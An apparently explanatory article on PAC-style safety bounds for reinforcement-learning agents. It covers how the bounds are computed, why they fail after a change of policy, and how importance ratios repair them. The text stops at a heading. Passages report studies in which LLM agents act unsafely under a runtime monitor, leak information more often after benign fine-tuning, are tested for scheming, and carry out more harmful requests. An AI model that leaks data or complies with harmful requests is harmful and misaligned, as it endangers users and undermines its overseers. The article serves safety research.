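# PAC-style safety bounds under a change of policy, and their repair by importance ratios

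## What a PAC-style safety bound certifies

A PAC-style safety bound is a statistical guarantee about how often an agent breaks a safety rule. PAC is a term from learning theory that stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to a tolerated failure rate, ε, and "probably" to a small chance, δ, that the test behind the guarantee was misleading. Engineers run the agent many times, count the runs that break the rule, and calculate the bound from that count. They don't need a model of the agent's surroundings, which makes the method attractive in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and such a model is usually unavailable. The guarantee covers the agent as it behaved in the test runs, and may no longer hold if someone changes its behaviour afterwards.

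### Policies, trajectories and violations

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to an office door. Halfway there, it can either follow the pavement around a loading yard or take a shortcut through the yard, where lorries reverse. The robot must never come within half a metre of a moving lorry.

The robot is the agent, and the yard, the lorries and everything else it meets make up the environment. A policy is the rule, usually random, by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. One delivery attempt is an episode. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one episode, up to a time limit T, called the horizon. A safety property, such as "keep away from lorries", classifies every possible trajectory as safe or violating. Safety properties can also be more complicated. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), a method for adapting a safe policy to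 a new task under a guarantee, allows any property that can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before, after or until something else. In its test case, a simulated robot must reach a goal within a time limit and stay out of a hazard until it gets there.

Write μ(s₀) for the probability that an episode starts in state s₀, π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and p(s′|s, a) for the probability that the environment then moves to state s′. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is the product of these terms along the way:

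P(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

When states and actions are continuous, as in most robotics, the probabilities become densities and the sums become integrals. The developer knows π because it is their own program. Nobody needs to know μ or p, because every run of the robot is a sample from P.

The violation probability is the sum of P(τ) over all violating trajectories. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut through the yard in 1 episode out of 100, 1 in 10 of those trips brings it too close to a lorry, and the pavement is always safe. Then the violation probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The tester doesn't know these figures and sees only finished runs.

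### Computing the bound

Suppose the tester records N trajectories and finds no violation. The runs must be independent: each starts from a fresh draw of the initial state, and the robot learns nothing between them. If v is the true violation probability, a clean sample has probability (1 − v)^N. Had v been larger than ε, that probability would have been below (1 − ε)^N. So the tester sets

δ = (1 − ε)^N, which gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/N),

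and claims that v is at most ε. The claim is false only if v exceeds ε and the sample came out clean all the same, and that happens with probability below δ.

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.003. When ε is small, it is close to ln(1/δ)/N, and ln 20 is about 3, so a sample with no violations supports a 95 per cent bound of about 3/N. The robot with v = 0.001 completes 1,000 runs without a violation about 37 times in 100. The tester then certifies a bound of 0.003, which is correct but three times the robot's true violation rate.

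In the remaining tests at least one run fails. The argument survives if the tester replaces the chance of a clean sample by the chance of k violations or fewer, which is a tail of the binomial distribution:

δ = Σ (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to k.

This sum shrinks as ε grows, so a computer finds the ε that solves it in no time. For 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05:

| Violations in 1,000 runs | Observed rate | Certified bound ε |
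| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0063 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.0105 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0169 |

The tester does not have to guess k beforehand. The bound rises with k, so for any given v it is too low only when k is at or below some cutoff, and the formula limits the probability of this to δ.

Cloete and colleagues ran their base policy, the safe policy they start from, about 10,000 times, set δ to 10⁻⁷ and obtained ε = 0.009. With no failures, a sample of that size would have given 0.0016, so some of the runs must have failed. Inverting the formula gives about 45 failures, a rate just under half a per cent. They choose the confidence level after collecting the trajectories, which does no harm as long as the choice doesn't depend on the number of failures. A tester loses the guarantee by choosing δ to make ε presentable after seeing the failures, or by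 adding runs until ε looks good.

### What ε and δ mean

The number ε caps the long-run share of future episodes that contain a violation, for the same policy in the same environment. This share is an average over everything that can happen in an episode. The delivery robot satisfies a bound of 0.003 even though one in ten of its trips through the yard ends in a violation, because it rarely goes there. Even with a small ε, a violation can be likely over many episodes. If the violation probability equals the certified 0.003, the next 1,000 deliveries contain at least one violation with probability 95 per cent.

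The number δ limits how often a sample is unrepresentative enough to make the bound false. *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) gives the extreme case, in which all N random draws turn out to be the same situation and nobody can generalise from them. If δ = 0.05, then over many repetitions the testing procedure produces a true bound at least 95 per cent of the time. This does not mean that a particular robot has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough, because its violation probability is a fixed number that the tester does not know. Giving a probability for that robot would require an assumption about how common safe robots are to begin with.

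Reducing δ takes far fewer extra runs than reducing ε by the same factor. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so Campi and colleagues recommend values like 10⁻¹⁰, "in practice zero". For ε = 0.003, a clean test takes 998 runs at δ = 0.05 and 7,664 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so a chance of error 500 million times smaller takes less than eight times as many runs. Making ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many.

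Each δ covers only one test. If a developer tries ten candidate policies on 1,000 runs each and ships whichever comes out clean, the chance of being misled can exceed δ. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among the candidates, so that each gets 0.005, corrects this and raises the bound for a clean sample from 0.0030 to 0.0053.

### The scenario approach

Cloete and colleagues take their bounds from the scenario approach, a theory in optimisation and control. It began with the problem of an engineer who wants to choose d numbers, such as the settings of a controller, so that the design meets a constraint for every possible value of some uncertain quantity. There are usually infinitely many such values, so Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed drawing N of them at random and optimising against those alone. The violation probability of the resulting design is the probability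 that it fails the constraint for a newly drawn value. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, applied the idea to control problems that are hard to solve against every possible case.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the sharp form of the guarantee. The probability, over samples, that the design's violation probability exceeds ε is at most

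Σ (N choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

The constraints must be convex (any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable), but the uncertain quantity can have any distribution. The count d matters because at most d of the sampled constraints determine the solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. When exactly d of them always determine it, the formula is an equality and cannot be improved. In one example, the engineer draws 1,650 random points in the plane and fits the narrowest strip that contains them all, which takes three numbers to specify. The new formula shows that the strip holds at least 99 per cent of the distribution, with a chance of error of about 10⁻⁵. The bound from the earlier theory put that chance at no more than 48.4, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1.

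Cloete and colleagues fit the testing of a finished policy into this form by introducing a single design variable, a threshold r. They give each trajectory a score that is non-negative only if the trajectory is safe; for the delivery robot, this could be its smallest distance to a moving lorry minus half a metre. They then make r as large as possible without exceeding any of the N recorded scores. This sets r to the lowest score, so the worst run alone determines it. With d = 1, the sum has only its i = 0 term, which is (1 − ε)^N. Therefore, except in a share δ of samples, a new trajectory scores below r with probability at most ε. If every recorded run was safe, r is zero or higher, so a violating trajectory must score below it, and the zero-violation bound follows.

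A later theorem, from *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2011), covers runs with failures. It lets the engineer discard k of the sampled constraints to get a better design. The bound is a binomial tail up to k + d − 1, multiplied by the factor (k + d − 1 choose k), where d is the number of design variables. For d = 1 the factor equals 1, and the bound reduces to the formula for k violations. With more variables the factor can be large. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) tightens the bound when the engineer discards constraints in multiples of d.

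For a fixed policy and a fixed property, the scenario approach gives the same numbers as the elementary argument. It also gives a bound, though a looser one, when the same data are used for both fitting and certifying. Fitting five parameters to 1,000 runs gives a bound of 0.0091 at δ = 0.05, the same as if nothing had been fitted and four of the runs had failed. This result requires the fitting problem to be convex. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem does not justify certifying a trained policy on its own training runs, and the test needs fresh ones. The samples can also be environments instead of trajectories. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) draws the parameters of the environment at random and bounds the risk that a policy fails in an unsampled environment.

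### High probability and expectation

All the bounds so far hold with high probability over samples. The original theorem of Calafiore and Campi is weaker because it guarantees only that the design's violation probability, averaged over samples, is at most d/(N + 1). With one variable, each of the N recorded runs and the next run is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the next run falls below the threshold with probability at most 1/(N + 1).

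For N = 1,000 that average is about 0.001, whereas 0.003 is a bound that holds for at least 95 per cent of samples. If no two runs ever tie, 37 per cent of samples produce a threshold whose violation probability is above 0.001, and 5 per cent produce one above 0.003. The average may be enough for someone who will calibrate thousands of robots, each on its own sample, but probably not for someone with one robot and one sample. Calafiore and Campi convert their average into a high-probability statement with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds m times its average with probability at most 1/m. At N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this gives a bound of 0.02, nearly seven times looser than the 0.003 from the direct formula.

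A guarantee in expectation averages the violation probability over samples, so it is meaningful only when the sample determines something, such as a threshold or the choice of policy. If the policy and the property are both fixed before the test, the violation probability is the same for every sample.

### Before and after deployment

Calafiore and Campi also separate what an engineer can claim before designing from what the engineer can check afterward. For the check, they suggest drawing a new batch of random samples and applying Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for estimating frequencies. With 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, its margin of error is 0.043, however few violations turn up. The binomial formula gives 0.003 for a batch with no violations, so it is much better for rare failures.

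Cloete and colleagues make the same distinction between prior and posterior bounds. A prior bound is available before a policy is deployed or even trained, while a posterior bound comes from running the policy and counting outcomes. They computed posterior bounds from 1,000 test episodes at each setting. For the unchanged base policy, the bound was about 0.025, compared with 0.009 from the original 10,000 runs. The policy is the same in both cases, and the smaller sample is enough to explain the difference.

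Another drawback of measuring is that the policy has to be run before it has a certificate. A policy that violates in 5 per cent of its runs will produce about 50 violations in a test of 1,000. These do no harm in a simulator, but in a yard with real lorries they are a strong reason to want a bound beforehand, calculated from trajectories already collected under the base policy.

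## Why the bound does not carry over to a changed policy

Suppose the developer has 1,000 clean runs of the delivery robot and then rewrites its routing rule to make it faster. The bound of 0.003 from those runs still holds, but only for the robot with the old rule. Cloete and colleagues trace the problem to the theorems of the scenario approach, which require independent samples from a single distribution. In reinforcement learning, every update of the policy changes the distribution of trajectories.

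### The premises of the bound

The formula δ = (1 − ε)^N depends on four premises, and a change to the robot or its surroundings can make any of them false.

The recorded trajectories must be independent, because the chance of N clean runs equals (1 − v)^N only when they are. Suppose the robot repeats its first route on every later run. That route goes through the yard with probability 0.05, and 1 trip in 10 through the yard ends in a violation, so a new robot has a violation probability of 0.005. Yet about 95 tests in 100 are clean and give a bound of 0.003, which is too low. With independent runs, fewer than 1 test in 100 would be clean.

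The derivation requires the next trajectory to come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, because it uses v for both the probability that a recorded run failed and the probability that the next run will fail. After a change of policy, these are two different numbers, and the recorded runs are evidence only about the first.

The bound applies only to the definition of "violation" used in testing. If the site manager raises the minimum distance to a lorry from half a metre to a metre, the robot drives exactly as before, but more of its trajectories count as violations. A tester who stored the full trajectories can recount the violations under the new rule, but one who stored only "safe" or "unsafe" for each trajectory has to collect new ones.

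The developer must also choose the policy before seeing the data, because picking whichever policy looked best on the recorded runs favours policies that did well there by chance.

### A true bound of 0.003 and a violation in every episode

If the yard were so busy that every trip through it ended in a violation, and the base robot took this shortcut in 0.1 per cent of episodes, its violation probability would still be 0.001. The bound of 0.003 from a clean test would therefore still be correct for the base robot. With the new routing rule, the robot would go through the yard every time, so its violation probability would be 1.

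The two figures are consistent because they describe different trajectory distributions. More testing of the base robot would not make its bound apply to the new robot. A million runs would contain about 1,000 violations and give a bound close to 0.001, but the new robot would still fail in every episode.

Without further assumptions, no calculation can extract a useful bound for the new robot from the old runs. Suppose the base policy never enters the yard and the new policy always does. The yard could be harmless (world A), or every trip through it could end in a violation (world B). Let U be any rule that turns the recorded runs into an upper bound on the new policy's violation probability.

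The base robot never sees the yard, so its runs have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does U. In world B the true value is 1, so a rule that errs with probability at most δ must give a bound of at least 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. Since U has the same distribution in world A, it is at least 1 just as often there, even though the new robot is perfectly safe. At δ = 0.05, the tester gets a vacuous bound at least 95% of the time, however large N is.

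The argument weakens only gradually if the base robot occasionally visits the yard. If it visits in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, a sample of 1,000 episodes contains no visit about 37 per cent of the time, in either world. In world B, the rule may give a bound below 1 in no more than 5 per cent of all samples. Even if none of those samples contains a visit, the rule must still give a vacuous bound in at least 86 per cent of the samples without a visit.

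The tester therefore needs some reason to exclude world B. A map of the yard and its traffic would provide one, but such a map is a model of the environment, and the method was supposed to work without a model. The tester could instead assume a link between the two policies, such as a cap on the importance ratio, which is the new policy's probability of an action divided by the base policy's. Without either kind of assumption, no procedure can reliably give a bound below 1 that holds in every environment.

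### Changes of policy, environment and starting conditions

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the start-state probability μ, the policy's action probabilities π and the environment's transition probabilities p. A developer who knows which of these has changed also knows what information is missing.

| What changes | Example | Term that changes | Premises that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
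| Policy | A new rule prefers the shortcut | π | Same distribution |
| Environment | Lorries reverse faster | p | Same distribution |
| Starting conditions or user inputs | Deliveries begin at rush hour | μ | Same distribution |
| Definition of violation | The minimum distance rises to a metre | None | Same meaning of "violation" |
| Policy, in response to the test data | The robot retrains on its recorded runs | π | Same distribution, policy fixed in advance |
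| Policy, during the test | The robot adjusts after every run | π | Same distribution, independence, policy fixed in advance |

For a language model that answers questions, the user's prompt is the starting state, so a new group of users changes μ even if the model stays the same. The developer can compare an old and a new policy directly, but μ and p are unknown before and after a change. Cloete and colleagues derive a bound for a new policy from a limit on the policy ratio alone. Their bound therefore requires the starting conditions and the environment to stay the same.

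Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, tested a change of starting conditions on a simulated quadcopter. The quadcopter flew to the middle of a room past four pillars that its controller didn't know about. Using 25 runs that ended in a collision and some safe ones, they marked out a region of states that resemble the recorded collisions, and an alarm went off when the quadcopter entered it. They set the region's size by conformal prediction, a method that ranks past scores to choose a threshold. If nothing changes, the alarm misses at most a share ε of the runs that end in a collision, on average over possible data sets.

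In the experiment, ε was 0.05 and the proportion of drone flights starting in the upper half of the room varied. When at least a quarter of the recorded collisions came from upper starts, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent for every mixture tested. When the data contained only lower starts, the miss rate rose sharply as upper starts became more common, because the alarm had no examples of collisions with the upper pillars.

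A bound on the violation probability is more fragile than this alarm's guarantee. The guarantee is about the share of collisions the alarm misses, so it can still hold when the frequency of collisions changes. The robot's violation probability, however, can rise if more deliveries start next to the yard, even though the test runs included every way of failing.

Moving from a simulator to reality changes the environment. Feldman and colleagues also flew a real drone 30 times, using a controller they had made more cautious with simulated flights. The drone's danger score stayed below the alarm threshold in simulation but occasionally exceeded it in the real room. They attributed this to errors in the simulated dynamics and in the estimates of the drone's position.

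Feedback covariate shift is a change in the sampled inputs or actions that depends on earlier data. In the example of the milder yard, the robot enters the yard in 1 episode out of 100, and 1 trip in 10 ends in a violation. Suppose the developer decides that if 1,000 test runs contain no violation, the robot will always take the yard from then on, because that is quicker, and otherwise it will never go there again. The test contains no violation 37 times in 100. In those cases the tester certifies a violation probability of at most 0.003, but the updated robot's is 0.1. If the tester applies the certificate to the updated robot, it is therefore false in 37 per cent of repetitions, against the 5 per cent that δ allows. The developer switches to the more dangerous policy only when the test happens to contain no violation. If the developer had chosen the new policy without looking at the runs,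 the choice would not depend on the test result.

### Small errors that compound

Even a policy that differs only slightly from the old one at each step can end up in states that the recorded runs never reached. Researchers know this problem from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings.

Suppose a learned copy of the base policy picks a wrong action with probability e = 0.001 at each step, measured in states that the base policy visits. If the copy always recovered at once, an episode of 100 steps would contain 0.1 wrong actions on average. But a wrong turn may take the robot off the pavement, to a spot that no recording covers. In the worst case every later action is wrong too, and the average rises to 4.9. Doubling the episode to 200 steps nearly quadruples that average, to 18.8.

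The chance that the copy has made a mistake by step t is at most te. Summing this over all T steps gives about T²e/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the copy's extra loss is at most T²e when the loss at each step is at most 1.

This quadratic law adds up costs over the steps. A violation either happens in an episode or doesn't, so a safety bound depends on the chance that the copy errs at least once, which is 9.5 per cent over the 100 steps. The base policy's runs contain no information about what happens to the robot after an error. Testing the copy on recorded states doesn't reveal the problem, because an error rate of one in a thousand looks excellent there.

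The usual remedy is to run the copy, record the states it reaches, ask the expert what to do in them, and retrain on the enlarged data set. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Meets Speed*, use a version of this to speed up a robot's controller. The expert is a slower controller that plans further ahead, and a neural network learns to estimate the cost of the part of the plan that the faster controller leaves out. They repeatedly run the faster controller with the current network and add the states it visits to the training data. This works because the expert is a program that can supply answers offline. The remedy doesn't give a tester a certificate in advance, because the extra data come from running the new policy.

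### Safety measures are policy changes too

A developer who finds a dangerous region will naturally tell the robot to avoid it. This changes the robot's actions, and therefore its policy, so the old data may no longer describe the remaining failures.

Feldman and colleagues tried this with their simulated drone. The original controller plans a short sequence of moves, carries out the first and then plans again. It hit a pillar in 52 per cent of the runs used to collect the data. They marked out the suspected region from 25 collisions, with ε = 0.1, and compared four ways of using the data to make the drone safer:

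| Controller | Collisions in 50 test runs |
| --- | --- |
| Backup: switch to following a recorded safe flight when the plan enters the region | 14% |
| Constrained: plan so as to stay out of the region | 32% |
| Penalised: allow entry into the region at a cost | 30% |
| Critic: switch to the actions that a learned risk estimate rates as safest | 50% |

The region should contain 90 per cent of the collision states, but only those of the original controller. A drone that stays out of the region can crash only outside it, so the region covers none of that drone's collisions. A simple calculation would have predicted a collision rate of about 5 per cent for the constrained controller, a tenth of the original 52 per cent, but it assumes that avoiding the region causes no new crashes elsewhere. In the experiment, the constrained and penalised controllers sometimes curved away from the pillars,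 but their crashes moved to the pillars' corners. Half the runs ended in collisions, while the critic's estimate stayed low. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the controller was using the critic in situations unlike any in the critic's training data.

The backup controller avoids part of the problem. Until the first alarm, the drone flies exactly as the original did, so that alarm is still calibrated. After that, the backup flies the drone, and the calibration data contain no runs in which it took over. Feldman and colleagues therefore describe their guarantee for the modified drone as heuristic. The predicted collision rate is ε times the original rate, assuming that nearly all remaining collisions come from missed alarms and that the backup rarely fails.

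The measured 14 per cent is nearly three times the predicted 5.2 per cent, though it comes from only 7 collisions and one data set. Feldman and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, using 20 data sets and 500 runs for each of ten values of ε. In that comparison, the backup controller approximately matched the predicted rate, while the other methods improved little or not at all as ε fell. The heuristic worked fairly well on this task, but it would need testing again with a different backup or room.

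The same difficulty arises when a monitor supervises an agent controlled by a language model. In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) record such an agent at work and reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They count how often one combination of facts follows another to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They call the chain PAC-correct if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is within ε of the true value. Here ε limits the estimation error, whereas in the earlier bounds it limited the probability of a violation.

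At every step, the monitor looks up the estimated probability that the agent will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if the estimate is below a threshold. In one example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The estimate is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent can turn off the stove before leaving. A stricter version of the monitor halts the agent.

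After a warning, the chain may no longer describe the agent, because the episode continues with a changed prompt. Halting doesn't cause this problem, since the agent behaves as it did in the recordings until it stops, and there is nothing left to predict afterward. The chain's transition probabilities reflect both the agent's policy and the environment. If the warning makes the agent less likely to walk away from a lit stove, the probability of that transition is no longer the recorded one. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues collect their recordings before deployment and don't update the chain while the monitor is running. The PAC guarantee therefore covers the agent that produced the recordings, but not the rest of an episode after a warning.

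Their measurements show how large the difference can be. In simulated household tasks, GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, behaved unsafely in 40.63 per cent of cases without the monitor and in 14.07 per cent with warnings at the 0.9 threshold. A chain that described the unmonitored agent perfectly would therefore overestimate the warned agent's unsafe rate by about 27 percentage points, well over the 10-point tolerance for which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate the required number of recordings. An overestimate is an error in the safe direction, but the direction is known here only because the warned agent was measured too. Halting the agent reduced the unsafe rate to 2.60 per cent, but it also reduced task completion from 59.38 per cent to 10.42 per cent.

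The chains in these experiments weren't certified even for the unmonitored agent. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recordings, but their analysis calls for between 530 and 100,000 for the household tasks at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The monitor was still useful, as the measured drop in unsafe behaviour shows.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A language model's policy is its probability distribution over the next piece of text, given the text so far. Fine-tuning changes that policy by training the model further on a smaller set of examples, to teach it a task or a style. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites Qi and colleagues (2023) among the early work showing that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless.

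*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports leak rates before and after fine-tuning for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In the test, the model acts as an agent with an opportunity to leak information. The original model leaked in 4.6 per cent of runs, and the rate rose to 15.5 per cent after fine-tuning on benign examples of an agent using software tools. If a tester had observed the original rate in 1,000 independent runs, the bound at δ = 0.05 would have been just under 6 per cent, less than half the fine-tuned model's rate. A model trained on adversarial examples leaked in about 24 per cent of runs, and filtering those examples made no meaningful difference. On separate tests for scheming, all the models scored zero before and after fine-tuning, so a tester who had defined violations that way would have detected no change.

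*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a similar pattern in open and closed models fine-tuned to browse the web or write code. The training demonstrations were benign and made the models better at their tasks, but the models also carried out more harmful requests and refused fewer.

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. Safety had deteriorated in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but had consistently improved in UltraMedical, so knowing that a model has had medical fine-tuning is not enough to predict even the direction of the change.

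The result can also depend on what the tester counts as a violation. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models on whether their answers were harmful and on whether they complied with the request instead of refusing. These measures differ because a model can give a safe answer without refusing. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth rounds of training while compliance rose overall. Further training would therefore make this model look safer to a tester counting harmful answers but less safe to one counting failures to refuse.

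## Multiplying the bound by the largest importance ratio

A developer who has rewritten the delivery robot's routing rule may know nothing new about the lorries, but can work out how much more often the robot will enter the yard. The importance ratio, which measures this change, is the probability of an action or a whole trajectory under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. Multiplying the old bound by the largest possible ratio gives a bound for the new policy before anyone has run it.

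### The change-of-measure identity

Suppose the base robot takes the shortcut in 1 episode out of 100, and a robot following the new rule takes it in 3 out of 100. Suppose also that 1 in 10 trips through the yard ends in a violation. At the junction, the importance ratio is 0.03/0.01 = 3 for the shortcut and 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, for the pavement.

The ratio for a whole trajectory τ is P_new(τ)/P_base(τ). Both probabilities contain the same start-state term μ(s₀) and the same environment terms p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ), so these cancel and only the policies remain:

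w(τ) = ∏ π_new(aₜ|sₜ) / π_base(aₜ|sₜ), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

The developer can compute w(τ) from the two programs and a recording of the episode. To get the new policy's violation probability, add up P_new(τ) over all violating trajectories and replace each P_new(τ) by w(τ) P_base(τ):

v_new = Σ w(τ) P_base(τ), summed over violating trajectories.

This is the change-of-measure identity. The right-hand side averages over the base policy's trajectories, counting each violating trajectory as w(τ) and each safe one as zero. For the robot, every violating trajectory has a ratio of 3, so the violation probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003.

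The identity requires the base policy to cover the new one, that is, to give positive probability to every action the new policy might take. If the base robot never enters the yard, the sum contains no yard trajectories and comes to zero, even if every trip through the yard ends in a violation. A deterministic base policy covers only itself. The developer must also know both policies' action probabilities, which rules out, for example, a human driver as the base policy. The environment and starting conditions must stay the same, or their terms don't cancel.

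### A cap on every action

Now suppose that no action in any state has a ratio above some number c, the per-step cap. A trajectory contains T actions, so its ratio is at most c^T. Putting this into the identity gives

v_new ≤ c^T × v_base ≤ c^T × ε.

The cap can't be below 1, because the new policy's probabilities would then add up to less than 1. The new bound, like the old one, is false with probability at most δ, because only the test of the base policy can go wrong by chance.

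This bound can be exact. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and the agent hits a hazard only if it moves towards it at every step. If the base policy does this with probability 0.5 at each step, the violation probability is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. A new policy that moves towards the hazard with probability 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2 for that action and a violation probability of 0.6^10 (about 0.006), which is exactly 1.2^10 times the old one. A similar example exists for any ε, c and T, provided c^T × ε is at most 1, so no formula that uses only these three numbers can give a tighter bound.

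The ten-step example shows that the bound can be tight when c > 1, although Cloete and colleagues write in an appendix that it is tight only in the trivial case c = 1. They reason that the base policy's probabilities, multiplied by c, add up to c, while the new policy's add up to 1, so the calculation includes an "artificial" probability of c − 1 in each state, for actions that the agent doesn't take. This explains well why the bound is usually loose. In the ten-step example, however, all the artificial probability falls on moves away from the hazard, and these never lead to a violation.

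The bound is very loose when a single dangerous action is enough to cause a violation. Suppose the base policy takes such an action with probability 0.00043 at each of 21 steps, which gives a violation probability of 0.009. A new policy that is 25 per cent more likely to take a dangerous action at every step has a violation probability of 0.011, but the formula gives 0.98. A tester without a model of the environment can't tell which of the two examples is closer to the truth, so the bound has to hold for the worse one. Later bounds replace the maximum of the ratio with an average.

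### One test for every policy under the cap

The developer may choose c and the new policy after studying the recorded runs, and doesn't have to divide δ among the candidates, as testing ten of them would require. Choosing a policy after looking at its test results normally invalidates the certificate. It doesn't here, because the inequality v_new ≤ c^T × v_base is a mathematical fact about any two policies that satisfy the cap, and doesn't depend on chance. If the bound on the base policy is true, the bound multiplied by c^T is true for all the policies under the cap at once, even if there are infinitely many.

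In an earlier example, a developer sent the robot through the yard in every episode if 1,000 test runs had been clean. The old certificate of 0.003 was then false, because the updated robot's violation probability was 0.1. The ratio for the shortcut is 1/0.01 = 100 and the policies differ nowhere else, so the corrected bound is 100 × 0.003 = 0.3, which holds but is too high to be reassuring. The developer still can't adjust the base policy during the test, because its bound requires independent runs of one fixed policy.

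A condition on the new policy alone can also cover many policies at once. *SafeAdapt* (2026) gives one in a proposition about agents that choose from a list of actions. If n actions are safe in the current state and their combined probability is above n/(n + 1), the most likely action is safe. With three safe actions, for example, the combined probability is above 3/4, so at least one safe action has a probability above 1/4, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/4. An agent that always takes its most likely action then acts safely under any policy that meets the condition. But this condition requires knowing which actions are safe in each state, and the cap on the ratio doesn't.

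### The theorems behind SPoRt

Cloete and colleagues reach the factor c^T by a slightly different route, which follows the states of an episode and not its actions. They write the cap as α. Choose a set of states for each time step, S₀ to S_T, and let Wₜ(s) be the probability density of being in state s at time t after staying inside the chosen sets up to then. Each step updates this density by the rule

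Wₜ₊₁(s′) = ∫ P(s′|s) Wₜ(s) ds if s′ lies in Sₜ₊₁, and 0 otherwise.

Here P(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′, averaged over the actions that the policy might take.

The paper's Theorem 2 supposes that, if both policies start from the base policy's density at step t, the new policy sends at most cₜ times as much probability to any next state as the base policy does. Then the new policy's probability of staying inside all the chosen sets is at most c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T times the base policy's. The proof is by induction, since each step multiplies the largest ratio of the new policy's density to the base policy's by at most cₜ.

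Nobody can check this condition directly, because it involves the unknown environment. Theorem 3 shows that a cap on the action ratios is sufficient, by summing over all the actions that lead to the same state. But the resulting factor can be larger than necessary. Suppose a robot has two motors that move it in the same way. The base policy uses each half the time, and the new policy always uses the first. The largest action ratio is 2, although the robot's movements haven't changed and Theorem 2 would allow a factor of 1.

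Theorem 4 uses this to bound the probability of a safety violation. It splits the violating trajectories into non-overlapping groups, each described by a sequence of sets, and adds up their probabilities. If the property is to avoid an unsafe region, each set is either that region or its complement, and a sequence violates the property if it includes the region. Each group's probability grows by at most the same product of factors, so the total does too. With the same cap c at every step, the new bound is ε_new = ε_base × c^T. The theorems also include factors for changes in the starting conditions and the environment, which equal 1 if only the policy changes.

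### Forcing a policy under the cap

The cap has to hold for every action in every state, including unrecorded states, so SPoRt enforces it while the policy runs. A neural network proposes a probability distribution over actions, called the task policy. If this proposal violates the cap in the current state, SPoRt replaces it with the closest distribution that satisfies the cap, called the projected policy, and the robot draws its action from that. SPoRt measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Because this check precedes every action, there is no need to search the states for violations.

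In SPoRt, both policies are diagonal Gaussians, meaning that each component of the action, such as the turning speed, follows its own bell curve with a mean m and a standard deviation s. For one component, the largest ratio between the new curve and the base curve is

(s_base/s_new) × exp[(m_new − m_base)² / (2(s_base² − s_new²))].

The formula holds only if the new curve is narrower than the base curve. If the new curve is wider, it has more probability far out in its tails, and the ratio there grows without limit. If the curves have equal width but different means, the ratio grows without limit on one side. A Gaussian policy can therefore change under a finite cap only by becoming less random.

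With several components, the ratios multiply, so the components share one allowance. Finding the closest permitted distribution is a convex problem, which a desktop computer solves in milliseconds even with many components. If the solver fails, the robot can use the base policy for that step.

The formula also shows how much freedom a given cap allows. If only one component changes, the mean can move this far:

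| Cap c | Largest shift of the mean, in base standard deviations | Standard deviation at that shift, relative to the base | Bound for T = 21 and ε_base = 0.009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.12 | 0.11 | 95% | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | 0.21 | 90% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 57% | Vacuous |
| 100 | 2.50 | 35% | Vacuous |

Because the shift is measured in standard deviations of the base policy, a more random base policy leaves more room for change. Cloete and colleagues therefore trained theirs to stay fairly random. But randomness can also cause violations, which raise ε_base and force the developer to set a lower cap. In a talk, Cloete and colleagues recommend the method for improving something the agent can already do, not for teaching it something entirely new.

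### Projected PPO

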